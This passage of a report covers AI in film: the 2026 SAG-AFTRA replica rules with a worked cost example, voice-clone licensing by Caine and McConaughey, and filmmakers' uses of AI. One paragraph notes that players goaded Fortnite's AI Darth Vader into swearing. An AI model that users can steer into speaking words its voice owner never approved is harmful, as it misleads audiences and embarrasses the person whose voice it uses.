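An actor's consent remains valid after death unless they limited it. If the actor never consented, the producer must ask whoever controls the actor's rights, usually the estate, or ask the union if that person cannot be found. Some members objected to giving the union this role. The union replied that the law often provides little protection for a dead actor's likeness in films, so the contract adds some. The union also planned a system for members to leave instructions. An actor who wants no posthumous performances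 should probably say so in the original consent as well.

The studio owns an employment-based replica but needs permission to use it. If the studio breaks the rules, the union can take the dispute to arbitration, but the arbitrator can award only money. A scene the actor never agreed to could therefore stay in the finished film, even if the actor is compensated for it.

### What changed in 2026

Negotiations for a new film and television agreement began on February 9, 2026, and ended in a tentative deal on May 2, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). Members finished voting on June 4, with 91.42% of ballots in favor, according to SAG-AFTRA's summer magazine (2026). Only about 19% of eligible members voted, according to Dalton (2026) in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, so about one in six actively supported the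 contract. A walkout had never seemed likely, which probably kept turnout down.

The agreement runs from July 1, 2026, to June 30, 2030, a year longer than usual, as the studios had requested. Ray (2026) reported in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* that members also ratified separate four-year contracts for television animation in late October.

The most important change for voices concerns replicas made without a scan, since ordinary recordings are enough to clone a voice. Under the 2023 definitions, a studio that cloned an actor's voice from dialogue recorded for a film could argue that the clone was neither employment-based, because the actor had not physically taken part in making it, nor independently created, because the actor worked on the film. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement*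 (2026), such a replica now counts as employment-based and has the same protections as one made from a scan.

The new agreement also limits later changes to a performance. An alteration counts as "scripted" only if the actor received the script by the last day they performed the scene, so a producer can no longer rely on a script written afterwards.

Studios will also need an actor's consent to dub them into another language with a digital replica. This applies to films that begin principal photography, the main period of shooting, on or after July 1, 2027. The 2023 agreement let studios do this without asking, and until the new rule takes effect, they can still make an American actor speak Spanish in their own cloned voice without consent.

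Producers used to negotiate the fee for an independently created replica freely, but they must now pay at least the union's day rate, plus residuals where a human performance would have earned them. The minimum hardly matters to stars, but it helps little-known actors who license a replica, because producers can no longer offer them fifty dollars.

The 2023 contract had no specific terms on storing digital replicas. Studios must now limit access to people with a legitimate business need and take commercially reasonable steps to prevent copying. A studio that sells a replica now also remains responsible for how the buyer uses it, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer agrees in writing to the same protections.

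The union also gained more control over digital replicas during strikes. Under the earlier terms, a studio could keep using a replica during a strike if the actor had consented beforehand. It can no longer do so if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work.

The studios made a more tentative commitment on synthetic performers. They agreed that they do not intend to use one in a role a human would otherwise play unless it adds "significant additional value" to the film, even compared with a digital replica of a real actor. If a studio breaks the commitment, the union can seek damages that may exceed what a human actor would have earned.

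Under the agreement, a studio must notify the union if an outside company pays for a licence to train a publicly available, commercial generative AI system on performances made under the contract. The union can then ask to discuss the licence and any payment to actors, but it cannot veto the licence. A studio could therefore sell the kind of training licence McCreary favors without asking or notifying the actors on screen.

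### Three days' work by a replica

Suppose a producer is making a feature film in January 2027 and hires an actor for one day, at the minimum rate, to play a lighthouse keeper. The script also has her walking along the shore and talking to her daughter. These scenes would take three more days to shoot, but the beach is available for only one, so the producer wants to use a digital replica of the actor for them.

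A producer who plans to scan an actor on a Thursday morning, when she has no other work on the film, must tell her by Tuesday morning. Since the 2026 agreement, the producer also needs a business reason for the scan, such as limited access to a beach location, but does not have to give it unless asked.

The actor must then agree to the scan and to the replica's scenes. The consent form should specify that a replica of her face and voice will play the shore scenes and speak the lines in an attached script. A form that mentions only "digital use in the film" would be too vague. If the producer later wants the replica to confess to a murder, the actor has to agree to that separately.

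AMPTP's *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026) list a minimum of $1,283 for a day performer through June 2027. The producer also pays pension and health contributions, which rose to 22% for actors other than extras on September 6, 2026, according to SAGindie's *NOTICE* (2026), a guide to the changes for low-budget filmmakers.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Acting in person | 1 day at $1,283 | $1,283 |
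| Scan on a separate day | 1 day at $1,283 | $1,283 |
| Replica's scenes | 3 days at $1,283 | $3,849 |
| Total wages | | $6,415 |
| Pension and health contributions | 22% of $6,415 | $1,411 |
| Total before residuals | | $7,826 |

The producer could avoid the scan fee by building the replica from footage of the actor's day on set. Her wages would fall to $5,132, including three days' pay for the replica's scenes, which would still require her consent. That is still more than the $4,456 weekly minimum, which would cover all four days in person. At these rates, using a replica instead of the actor does not save on her wages, so any savings would have to come from the location, crew or schedule.

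The actor's pay depends heavily on the producer's estimate of how long the scenes would have taken to shoot. If the producer decides in good faith that the shore scenes would have taken two days instead of three, the actor gets $1,283 less. The estimate also ignores overtime, which is common on real shoots. On an ultra-low-budget film the minimum is $257 a day, so three days of replica work would cost $771 if the same formula applied.

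The contract requires the actor's signed consent. The producer should also keep a dated copy of the notice, the script the actor received, the basis for the three-day estimate, the payroll records and a list of people with access to the replica. Without these, the producer would struggle to defend the estimate or the scope of the consent in arbitration.

Suppose the producer also wants an opening shot of the same coast from the air and generates it with AI. No actor appears in the shot, so the actors' agreement requires no notice, consent or payment. The wage tables set a minimum of $2,234 a day for an airplane pilot on location, but the AI rules do not require the producer to pay this if the producer hires no pilot. For this shot, the useful records are the ones McCreary recommends for showing what people contributed to a film.

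Adding people to the shot could change this. If it included a convincing AI-generated fisherman in a role an actor would otherwise have played, the producer would have to notify the union and bargain with it over the character. If it had a voice-over in the cloned voice of the actor playing the lighthouse keeper, she would have to consent to the new lines.

### What practitioners found unclear

In July 2026, lawyers and others who work for advertisers, agencies and talent discussed the digital replica rules in the union's contract for commercials at a conference in Chicago. The contract had been in force for about a year, but they were still working out what counts as a digital replica and what is an established digital technique, according to Loeb & Loeb's *AI Issues with Talent and Production Roundtable* (2026). The film agreement probably raises a similar problem, because it lets producers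 continue their "historical practices" in digital effects. Effects artists have been smoothing skin and replacing stunt performers' faces for years. When new software does the same job with a model of the actor's face, it is debatable whether the producer has made a replica or just used a better version of an old tool.

The group also discussed where the contract applies and whether one standard consent form could suit every performer. Many members were already writing stricter consent forms for non-union jobs in states that did not yet require them. This suggests that rules from a few states and the union may spread through such forms before any national law passes.

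The commercials contract is also more permissive about future work. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), an advertiser can get a performer's consent for replicas in commercials it has not yet hired them for, provided the description is specific enough. An actor who works in both films and commercials may therefore give away different rights by signing similar consents.

The greatest uncertainty in the new film agreement is the meaning of "significant additional value". In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, insiders said that the union and studios had not agreed on a definition. A studio might argue that a synthetic performer adds value because it never ages between sequels or because audiences are curious about it. It might even claim that a lower budget adds value. The union would surely reject that, but an arbitrator may have to decide.

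### Whether actors can refuse

A producer can refuse to hire an actor who will not consent to a replica. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, admits this in an answer to members that begins "The short answer is yes". For an actor who needs the job, consent may be little more than a condition of employment. Such an actor can use the forty-eight hours to call an agent, but may still have no other offer.

The union points out that producers could already make scanning a condition of employment, and did so less openly. Some actors found out only when they arrived on set, or had already agreed to it in the small print. Actors now learn about scanning in advance and know how the producer intends to use the replica. This is a real improvement, although it adds more to their knowledge than to their bargaining power. The requirement for a business reason might discourage a studio from scanning everybody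 just in case, but its effect is limited because the studio does not have to disclose the reason automatically.

The minimum payment probably protects these actors better than the right to refuse. An actor who feels obliged to agree still gets paid for the three days, and the studio has less incentive to demand the replica. Freeman, by contrast, can turn down a film, and a studio that wants his name on the poster has to take his terms seriously.

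Many members also fear that synthetic performers will take their jobs altogether. Before the 2026 negotiations, the union was expected to ask that whenever a studio used one, it pay a compensation fund what an actor would have earned. People called this the "Tilly Tax", after Tilly Norwood. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the AMPTP would not consider it, because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Studios generally dislike writing rules for technology before they have used it. Their concern about getting the details wrong is reasonable, but waiting would leave actors negotiating after some had already lost work.

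Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that the agreed process will discourage studios from using synthetic performers. He expects it to take about a month, which could disrupt a shooting schedule, and thinks studios will not want to risk an arbitrator's decision. He also argues that a digital replica can do nearly everything a synthetic performer can, so a studio will struggle to prove it needs a synthetic performer.

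His argument works best for a single production with a tight schedule. A studio planning a synthetic character for a ten-film series could easily spare a month, and a favorable ruling would give it a useful precedent. A fixed payment would have been more predictable and would have removed at least the saving on wages. Even so, the agreement is stronger than the 2023 one.

### The framework from Kathleen Kennedy's group

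Outside contract negotiations, filmmakers and technologists had been meeting to discuss AI. Kathleen Kennedy, a producer who ran Lucasfilm for many years, organized the meetings with Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute. The first took place in November 2023 at the Los Angeles studio of Refik Anadol, an artist who works with AI, and later ones moved to the institute's campus. The group kept the meetings private until August 20, 2026, when the Hollywood newsletter The Ankler published the group's first public statement with an account by Rushfield (2026), in *First Look*.

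About 120 people attended the event that produced the statement. Rushfield says the people at the meetings included Oscar-winning filmmakers, well-known actors, studio executives and major figures from Silicon Valley, but he had agreed not to reveal the full list. Those he names include Mira Lane, a vice president at Google. He and his editor had attended the meetings, so his account is well informed but not independent.

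The group's main proposal is that Hollywood should stop treating all AI as the same thing. "AI" can mean a familiar editing tool or a machine-generated performance that replaces an actor, so people who argue about it may have quite different uses in mind. The framework separates these uses into categories, including "Human Generative Workflows", in which people keep detailed creative control over what generative AI produces.

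The idea of human creative control is helpful for shots without actors, such as the aerial view of the coast. But creative control doesn't establish consent, because a director could supervise every syllable of a cloned voice even if the actor never agreed to the cloning.

The framework is a public statement by a private group and isn't binding, so a studio can ignore it without facing arbitration or damages. It may still have some influence because powerful people helped shape it and, according to Lane, the institute's trustees include the heads of the big studios and representatives of all the guilds.

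McCreary also wants filmmakers to set standards before technology companies do, and her remarks about "invisible AI" raise much the same problem that Kennedy's group started from. The group's method differs slightly, though, because it developed its standards with people from technology companies. This might make the standards more practical, since those people know what the tools can do, but it also gives the companies an early say in which uses seem acceptable.

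The union agreement comes closer to what McCreary is asking for, because producers who sign it have to obey it. Technology companies are also on the other side of this agreement, since the AMPTP's members include Amazon, Apple and Netflix, but as employers they have accepted enforceable limits. The contract does much less about companies that only build AI models. These companies can train their software on an actor's performances without hiring the actor, and the 2026 agreement requires only a notice to the union when a studio sells a licence.

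Filmmakers could make parts of Kennedy's framework binding by writing them into individual contracts or future agreements between the studios and the unions. The actors' current agreement runs until mid-2030, and AI tools will probably have changed a lot by then.

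## Actors who license their voices

The union's rules mostly concern replicas that a producer wants for a particular film, but an actor can also license a voice clone to a technology company, which may then offer it to customers. On November 11, 2025, at an event in San Francisco, ElevenLabs announced agreements with Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey. Caine lets other people use his cloned voice, while McConaughey uses his clone himself.

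### What Caine and McConaughey agreed to

Caine's voice is available in two places, one of which is the Iconic Marketplace, where companies can ask to use a famous voice. It opened with the voices of Caine and more than 25 others, including Maya Angelou and Liza Minnelli. A customer describes the format, audience and intended use, and ElevenLabs passes the request to the rights holder, according to PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Lets Brands Rent History’s Most Famous Voices*. The rights holder has to approve each commercial use and sign terms before anyone generates audio. The Decoder reports that the customer and the rights holder set those terms directly. Caine, or whoever acts for him, should therefore be able to refuse a request from a casino, for example, while accepting one from a documentary.

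Caine's clone is also available in ElevenReader, an app that reads text aloud, where users can have it read them books, articles and PDFs. Caine agreed to this without knowing what those texts would be. ElevenLabs did not announce any approval step for individual documents, and one would hardly be practical in a reading app.

Scroll.in reports that self-publishing authors can put audiobooks made with voices from ElevenLabs' catalogue, which includes a clone of Caine's, on Spotify. If the marketplace's rule on commercial uses applies to these audiobooks, an author would need Caine's approval before selling one that uses his voice.

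McConaughey is an investor in ElevenLabs and uses its software to produce a Spanish audio edition of his newsletter, *Lyrics of Livin'*, in a clone of his voice. The announcement did not offer his voice to anyone else. He publishes the newsletter, so he decides what the clone says, although it would also read out any translation mistakes.

ElevenLabs did not disclose Caine's fee or the size of McConaughey's investment. It did say that its general Voice Library had over 10,000 voices at the time of the announcement and had paid out more than $11 million. Performers in the library earn money each time someone uses their voice, according to Malay Mail (2026). The payouts average roughly $1,100 per voice, though the popular voices probably earned most of the money. Caine presumably negotiated much better terms.

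In the company's press release, Caine said the technology was "not about replacing voices; it's about amplifying them", and that it could preserve voices and help new storytellers. McConaughey said a Spanish edition would let him reach more people, and he praised the company's products. Both men had a business interest in promoting the company. McConaughey's reason is still easy to accept, because he wanted his own voice in a language he wasn't recording in. Caine's claim about replacement is more doubtful, as the company's largest production with his voice suggests.

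### The *Odyssey* audiobook

On June 23, 2026, ElevenLabs released a 13-hour audiobook of Homer's *Odyssey* narrated by a clone of Caine's voice. Christopher Nolan's film of the poem was due in American cinemas on July 17. Caine has often worked with Nolan but is not in the film. Jack McDermott, who leads marketing for ElevenLabs' app, said the company wanted to show what its licensed voices could do, TheWrap reported. The audiobook was free and available only on ElevenReader, so it was at least partly an advertisement for the app.

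Four producers made the recording in six weeks. They used William Cullen Bryant's translation from the 1870s, which is out of copyright, so they didn't have to pay a translator. ElevenLabs' models generated all the audio: the narration, 20 other voices, the music and the sound effects. The supporting voices came from the company's library, according to Malay Mail. The people whose voices were used were therefore due a payment, though none of them performed a scene.

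Caine's narration of *The Odyssey* was also AI-generated. ElevenLabs said that it had consulted him and that he had approved the use of his voice and the promotional material, according to The Express Tribune's *Michael Caine’s AI-generated voice narrates new 'The Odyssey' audiobook before Nolan’s movie* (2026). In its announcement, the company quoted him as saying it was "a pleasure to be a part of this retelling".

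Some readers thought Caine should have just recorded the poem himself. One pointed out that he hadn't lost his voice and "could have done this in his PJs", according to the listening guide *‘The Odyssey’*. A narrator typically spends about two hours in the studio for each finished hour, so the whole poem would have taken Caine about a working week. That is a lot of reading aloud for a man of 93, but much less than the six weeks the producers spent. He would also have read only the narrator's part, since other voices played the characters.

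The guide also questioned the need for an AI version and recommended several recordings by people, including Ian McKellen's reading of the Robert Fagles translation, which is also about 13 hours long, and Claire Danes's reading of Emily Wilson's. These objections were about whether the recording should exist and do not show that the clone reads Homer badly.

Edoardo Ballerini, an audiobook narrator, was more worried about what would follow ElevenLabs' *Odyssey*. He told *The New York Times* that publishers would license celebrity voices for more and more projects, leaving less work for everyone else, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The ‘Odyssey,’ One of the World’s Oldest Stories, Gets a Modern Spin*. The *Odyssey* alone is weak evidence of this, because ElevenLabs might not have paid human actors to make a free promotional recording. But the company had already released *The Wonderful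 Wizard of Oz* in a clone of Judy Garland's voice and Sherlock Holmes stories in a clone of Laurence Olivier's.

Ballerini's argument is strong because a clone isn't limited by the actor's schedule. A famous actor can record only so many books in a year, so publishers have to hire somebody else for the rest. Caine's clone could narrate a hundred books in the same week if he approved them. His fee might still keep most publishers away, but he could lower it without doing any more work.

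Listeners may resist licensed voice clones less than narrators would like. At a panel covered by Publishers Weekly, a speaker named Gustafsson said that the audience for AI voices was still very small and that people chose a human narrator when they could. But she added that licensed clones of very popular narrators got "a big amount of listens". If so, listeners mainly dislike anonymous synthetic voices, and a clone of someone they already enjoy is a more serious competitor to human narrators.

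Dustin Blank, who oversees talent partnerships at ElevenLabs, told *The New York Times* that audiences would decide. That is partly true, but audiences can choose only among the versions that publishers pay for, and many books get just one. Working narrators can license clones of their own voices. Scroll.in reports that Audible, Amazon's audiobook company, lets selected narrators make money from these replicas. This helps narrators with a following more than those still looking for a first job.

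### Darth Vader in *Fortnite*

James Earl Jones, who died in September 2024, agreed during his lifetime to let AI recreate his Darth Vader voice. He signed an agreement allowing Respeecher, a voice-cloning company, to use his archived recordings, according to Carcasole in *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*. The recreated voice appeared in the 2022 television series *Obi-Wan Kenobi*.

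In May 2025, with the support of James Earl Jones's family, Epic Games added a Darth Vader to its online game *Fortnite* who could talk with players. A language model wrote his replies and voice software spoke them. Michael Caine could approve a script in advance, but nobody could approve Vader's replies because they did not exist until a player said something. Players soon got the character to swear and shared the clips. Epic said it had fixed the problem within half an hour.

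Jones had consented to the use of his voice but had not approved those sentences. The harm was probably small, since the audience heard a fictional villain and knew that the actor had died. A conversational clone of Freeman speaking as himself would be riskier, because people might take its answers for his opinions. In April 2026, Epic released a version of the technology that lets people who build their own *Fortnite* worlds add talking AI characters, Carcasole reports.

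The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, said that it celebrated the right of members and their estates to control their replicas, and it did not object to the recreation itself. It complained that Llama Productions, the Epic subsidiary that employs the game's performers under a union contract, had replaced human work with AI. Other actors had previously matched Vader's voice in video games, and the union wanted to negotiate terms for uses that took such jobs away.

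The union filed a charge on May 19, 2025, with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces much of American labor law. According to Newsday, the union alleged that the company had changed working conditions without notice or a chance to bargain. The law firm Proskauer describes the dispute as more about process than technology. A charge is only an allegation, and the board investigates before deciding whether to pursue it.

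Still, the complaint identifies people on whose behalf Jones could not consent. A human sound-alike may earn a living from work that a famous voice attracts but its owner does not want to do. Freeman's deal with the English company gave work to such a performer. If he had licensed a clone instead, he might have earned the same fee, but the sound-alike would have earned nothing.

### What Freeman recorded for Waze and Zuckerberg

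Freeman lent his voice to technology products years before he complained about AI copies. On February 22, 2016, Waze, Google's navigation app, began offering his voice to American drivers. He spoke in character as Vice President Trumbull from *London Has Fallen*, which opened on March 4, and the voice was available only for a limited time, according to *Morgan Freeman Lends His Voice To GPS Navigation*. Fortune (2016) called it a marketing tie-in and did not know what he was paid.

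WISH-TV's *Morgan Freeman can now be the voice of your GPS* reported that Freeman told Waze drivers he might be the country's vice president but they were the president of the car. Waze's celebrity voices were then sets of recorded phrases. Freeman would have recorded the jokes and each of the standard directions, and the app played them in the order the route required. It could join "in half a mile" to "turn left", but it could not have him recommend a restaurant unless he had recorded the line.

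In December 2016, Freeman became the voice of Jarvis, an AI assistant that Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg had built for his home. Zuckerberg had asked the public who should voice it and received about 50,000 comments, with Freeman the clear favorite. *Morgan Freeman Is Mark Zuckerberg's Robot Butler* (Close, 2016) reports that Zuckerberg telephoned Freeman, who agreed at once.

Jarvis, the AI assistant Mark Zuckerberg built for his family, looks more like a modern AI voice. However, Fox News' *Zuckerberg builds custom AI system for his family* reported, from an interview in Fast Company, that Freeman was to record only a limited set of commands. Jarvis already had a synthesized voice that could handle anything Freeman had not recorded. ABC11's *Mark Zuckerberg unveils Morgan Freeman-voiced AI assistant* (2016) reported that in Zuckerberg's demonstration video, the assistant refuses a request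 to play the band Nickelback, saying "There are no good Nickelback songs". Freeman very probably recorded that line for the video. None of the reports suggests that Zuckerberg cloned Freeman's voice, and there is no public list of everything Freeman recorded.

Zuckerberg may not have paid Freeman. Close wrote that Facebook had not disclosed how much Freeman would receive, which assumes a fee, while Fox News said it was unclear whether there was one. The Waze recordings may have been part of his work promoting the film. The two jobs are therefore poor evidence of what he would charge for a licence, but they show that he was willing to let a machine play his voice when he had spoken the words himself.

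That gave him control that Caine has only partly kept. Freeman could refuse a line in the script, and once he left the studio, the company had only the sentences he had recorded. A marketplace licence gives an actor nearly the same control if the actor approves the full script, but a licence for a reading app or a conversational character doesn't, because the customer can keep producing new sentences.

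### Whether a licence would answer Freeman's objections

A licence would address Freeman's complaint about pay better than his complaints about false words and privacy. He could set a price and collect it without going to a studio, which at 89 might appeal to him. Licensing could also help him in court. Part of Tom Waits's award was for the market value of his services, and a few signed licences would be good evidence of what companies pay for a clone of Freeman's voice. But he would earn nothing from anyone who copied his voice without going through the marketplace, and his income would not help narrators who lost work to his clone.

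Whether a licensed voice clone says things the actor hasn't accepted depends more on the details of the contract than on the fee. Suppose a publisher wants a clone of Freeman's voice to read a history of jazz. If Freeman approves the finished text and the publisher cannot change it, the clone reads only words he has accepted, even though he never spoke them. If he approves only "an audiobook about music", an editor could add a chapter he disagrees with.

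ElevenReader carries a different risk. A user could paste in an invented confession, have Caine's clone read it and record the result on another phone. That recording could deceive people. Anyone can make a similar fake with unlicensed software, so the app adds little to what a determined forger can do. In this case, though, Caine would be embarrassed by a fake made with a voice he had agreed to supply.

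Licensing does least for privacy. It gives the actor more say over who uses the voice, and Freeman might consider that enough. But he would have to trust a company to hold a high-quality clone of his voice and keep it secure. ElevenLabs' announcements about Caine do not specify how long the licence lasts, whether he can withdraw his voice, or who will approve uses after he dies. Freeman does not want anyone to create him with AI, except for impossible feats. Someone who feels that way would lose some privacy by licensing and gain mainly money.

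### Whether licences reduce unauthorized copies

The best argument for licensing as a remedy is the one McCreary made for ClickStar, that some people will stop taking something illegally once they can buy it. A publisher that wants a famous narrator and has a budget may well prefer a signed agreement to a lawsuit. If a publisher was behind the apparent Freeman book clip, it might have been such a customer.

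Most of the copies Freeman has complained about came from people who would not have ended up licensing his voice. He would turn down the sellers of a fake Alzheimer's cure, and they would clone him anyway. Justine was making a joke about a holiday and probably wouldn't have submitted a project request and waited for his lawyers. PYMNTS points out that the marketplace protects voices whose owners have joined it but cannot stop people from using other software to clone those voices or any others. There appears to be no public count of fake Caine recordings from before and after November 2025, so any claim about an effect on their number would be a guess.

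A licence might even make fakes harder to challenge. As far as is publicly known, Freeman has not authorized a voice clone, so his fans can assume that any AI version of him is unauthorized, and a platform that receives his complaint does not have to look for a contract. With Caine, fans and platforms have to ask whether he approved the particular use. A fraudulent advertiser could plausibly label a video "official AI voice" because Caine does have one.

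A public list of approved uses would solve much of this. In the same month as the audiobook, an organization that the actor Cate Blanchett co-founded launched the Human Consent Registry, which records whether a person allows AI tools to use their voice, likeness or movement. Software can read the entries, so a voice-cloning company could check them before accepting a recording, though the companies most likely to check are also the most likely to ask permission already. Smithsonian magazine notes that there is no clear way to enforce the entries yet.

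Caine's licensed clone has at least made voice deepfakes easier to study. In August 2026, the University of York's *Sir Michael Caine lends his voice to AI deepfake research* announced an experiment by Ben Gibb-Reid and Jennifer Williams to find out how well members of the public can tell the clone from genuine recordings of him. Since many participants will already know Caine's voice, the experiment may help show whether familiarity keeps listeners from being fooled by a good copy.

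## Other filmmakers who have adopted or refused AI

Directors who use generative AI are mostly making decisions about other people's work, unlike Caine and McConaughey, who were deciding what to do with their own voices. In 2026, Martin Scorsese and Jon Erwin both defended using AI, and most of the complaints came from crews and viewers rather than the performers on screen.

### Scorsese's storyboards

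In June 2026 Scorsese became an adviser to Black Forest Labs, a German company whose FLUX models generate images from written descriptions. The team behind Stable Diffusion, an early image generator, founded the company, and investors last valued it at $3.25 billion, according to the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA.

Scorsese uses FLUX for storyboards. In a statement published by Black Forest Labs, he said that he had drawn his own for 70 years and had always found it hard to show a cast and crew what he saw in his head. He can now give his production designer, art designer and cinematographer clearer pictures "for them to build on". He had recently tried this on one scene and called it "creatively freeing".

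He defended the tool partly by arguing that cinema is only about 125 years old, so filmmakers should be open to change. He had already used 3D in *Hugo* and de-aging technology in *The Irishman*. He also said that time costs money before a shoot and that FLUX let him work faster without losing quality. California Globe quotes a further argument, that planning this way would mean "less wear and tear on the crew".

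The Art Directors Guild, a union whose members include storyboard artists, illustrators and production designers, condemned Martin Scorsese for embracing generative AI. Its statement, reprinted in The Playlist's *Art Directors Guild Blasts Martin Scorsese For Embracing Job-Killing Generative AI*, said that the software was doing jobs that rightfully belonged to guild members. The guild also said that developers had probably scraped artists' work to train it, without consent or payment. It called the idea that AI could match its members' contributions "a betrayal of the collaborative nature of cinema".

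Scorsese has a reasonable answer to the complaint about jobs, at least for his own films. If he has always drawn his own storyboards, FLUX may have replaced only his own drawing. A commenter on TheWrap's *Martin Scorsese Slammed by Art Directors Guild for AI Support* added that most storyboards are little better than stick figures, so generating them with AI would hardly end art direction.

But a finished picture, unlike a stick figure, also specifies the wallpaper, furniture and light, which illustrators and designers are paid to propose. Scorsese said in the company's promotional video that the idea was, in a way, "to make a film in your private room" and then pass it on to the crew. The designers can still make changes, but they would be responding to a fairly complete picture by a famous director. His endorsement also reaches directors who can't draw and would otherwise have hired someone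 to draw for them.

Scorsese's manager, Rick Yorn, co-founded BroadLight Capital, the investment firm that introduced Scorsese to Black Forest Labs and has invested in it. The director Boots Riley speculated that Scorsese had financial reasons for the partnership, according to Ground News' *Martin Scorsese’s promotion of AI company called a ‘betrayal’ by directors union*. Even without a financial motive, an adviser's praise in a promotional video is weak evidence of how well a product works. TheWrap noted that it was unclear whether Scorsese had used FLUX on his next film, *What Happens at Night*.

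Scorsese's team arranged a private call with Dina Lipton, the guild's president, and told her that he did not mean to belittle the people who work behind the scenes. *Martin Scorsese pod ostrzałem po słowach o AI* (Piwoński, 2026) repeats a Page Six report that the talks then stalled and a planned second meeting never took place.

### The AI shots in *Young Washington*

Erwin's historical drama about George Washington's early military career opened in American cinemas on July 3, 2026. Unlike Scorsese's storyboards, its AI images appear in the finished film. D'Silva reported that Erwin told Variety AI had enhanced about 100 shots. A feature usually has well over a thousand shots, so these were probably a small part of the film.

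Erwin's main example was a scene in which Washington and a companion nearly drown in an icy river. The crew built a 50-foot pool in Ireland and added artificial ice. Erwin filmed close-ups of the actors on a raft in water that was not cold, and generated the wider shots with AI, according to Hiru News. He said this was safer and more affordable, and let the production stay in Ireland.

The safety came mostly from filming in the pool. A crew could have shot the same close-ups there and had effects artists build the rest of the river by conventional means, without exposing anyone to more cold. AI reduced the cost of making the river look big, but Erwin did not give a dollar figure, so the size of the saving is hard to judge.

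In another scene, he filmed two employees in street clothes and used AI to turn them into British soldiers in period uniform. He also employed an AI producer and five AI artists. Those numbers roughly match a viewer's screenshot of the credits, which lists one AI producer, four AI artists and one person under "AI Utility".

Many of the early complaints were about how the film looked. Tan (2026), in *George Washington Biopic Slammed for Reportedly Using AI by Viewers and Critics*, quotes the critic Robert Kojder on its "unmistakable, hideous generative AI" in the war scenes. Another critic, Brian Orndorf, found the battle effects "iffy" but was not sure they were AI. Alexander Burns, a historian of the Continental Army, examined clips of the 1754 battle of Fort Necessity. He pointed out a left-handed musket, a soldier who seemed to date from anywhere between 1050 and 1750, and a man with a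 percussion cap, a 19th-century firing device.

Burns's complaint is the most useful of these because it doesn't depend on taste. A costume supervisor who has to find a musket for each extra is likely to notice a wrong one, but when a model generates the muskets, someone has to inspect every one afterwards. However, Burns inferred from such details that the clips were AI-generated, and Erwin said that some viewers had mistaken conventional effects for AI. Orndorf's uncertainty suggests that this happens.

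Other viewers objected to the use of AI regardless of how it looked. One said "no thank you" to a film that credits "ai artists". Some were annoyed that the AMC cinema chain had shown the film as a mystery screening, where the audience buys tickets without knowing the title.

Erwin has made larger claims for his Amazon series *The Old Stories: Moses*, which stars Ben Kingsley. TheWrap reported that the series took half the usual time and budget, and Erwin said the first episode took three months instead of six. The Miami Herald reported that he filmed all three episodes in one week with a crew of 100 who never left Los Angeles. AI generated much of the architecture, the desert and the supernatural events.

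Erwin has a business interest in these numbers. Broadcast reported that in April 2026 he became chief executive of Innovative Dreams, a production services company set up with Amazon Web Services and the AI company Luma. The one-week shoot is easier to check than the saving of half, because nobody also made the series conventionally for comparison.

### What Gyllenhaal and Nolan objected to

Maggie Gyllenhaal tried AI before she rejected it. Her 17-minute film *Flesh Impact* imagines Marilyn Monroe at 100, played by Ellen Burstyn, with Dakota Johnson as the younger Monroe. At a discussion during the Venice Film Festival in September 2026, Gyllenhaal said the film's commissioners had asked her to use AI trained on Monroe films they had licensed. She agreed because she was curious. CP24's *Director Maggie Gyllenhaal ditched AI for Marilyn Monroe film* (2026) quotes her as saying that "it fundamentally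 did not work."

TechRadar's *I’ve seen AIs of me sitting with Obama* describes her in a headline as "pressured". She said she was "asked", and "I went for it" does not sound as if she was forced. Still, a request from the people paying for a film is hard to ignore, and a less established director might have felt obliged to keep the results.

Gyllenhaal gave up because it did not work, a reason that would no longer hold if a better model produced the Monroe she wanted. Someone who objects to copying Monroe at all could still object. The licences for the films would not answer that objection, since Monroe died in 1962 and never agreed to be copied.

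George Clooney spoke at the same event about deepfakes that show him in invented conversations with Barack Obama. His complaint is nearly the same as Freeman's about being made to say words he never said. Gyllenhaal, by contrast, was describing a tool she had been free to stop using.

Christopher Nolan, who became president of the Directors Guild of America in 2025, has demanded that studios protect finished films from AI recreation by other people. He does not oppose the technology itself, and in a 2023 interview with *Wired* he called machine learning an extraordinary step forward for visual effects.

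Nolan has to ask the studios because American directors seldom own their films. If a stranger used AI to remake a scene from *Oppenheimer*, the studio, but generally not Nolan, could sue for copyright infringement. The studio may also be tempted to license its films to AI developers, as McCreary suggests owners do. Unless the licence limits what the model may produce, it could make the recreations Nolan fears easier to create, with the owner's permission.

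### Who is copied and whose work is replaced

These cases are easier to compare by asking whether the filmmaker copied a performer, whether that performer agreed, and whose work the software replaced.

| Case | Performer copied? | Consent | Work replaced or reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorsese's storyboards | No | Not needed from actors | Possibly storyboard artists and illustrators |
| River scene in *Young Washington* | Possibly, if the actors appear in the generated wide shots | They played the scene, but the terms are not public | Conventional effects artists and a location crew |
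| Soldiers in *Young Washington* | Two employees, altered from real footage | They took part in the filming | Costume staff and perhaps extras |
| Gyllenhaal's abandoned AI version | Monroe, apparently | She could not give it, though the films were licensed | Possibly the actress playing the younger Monroe |
| Revelations Entertainment | No known case | Company policy is to document consent and payment first | Unknown |

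Neither Scorsese nor Erwin appears to have put a performer on screen without consent, and the river scene is close to the exception Freeman allows for feats an actor could not do. The AI version of Monroe is closest to what Freeman complains about. According to Daily Herald, a similar argument followed the first look at an AI recreation of the late Val Kilmer, although that film had his family's consent.

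The order of these filmmakers changes if the question is whether AI replaced people's work. After the Monroe experiment was abandoned, the part went to two actresses. A union accuses Scorsese of taking its members' jobs, even though he copied nobody. The standard of human creative control that Kathleen Kennedy's group proposed doesn't help answer this question, because Scorsese and Erwin both direct the software closely.

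On present evidence, Revelations' use of AI is closest to Scorsese's. McCreary has said that AI takes days off the development of her projects, which, like Scorsese's use of it, happens before filming. If that means generating pictures for a pitch document, it affects the illustrator who used to draw them, and the company's policy on actors would not cover that person.

### Jobs in film production

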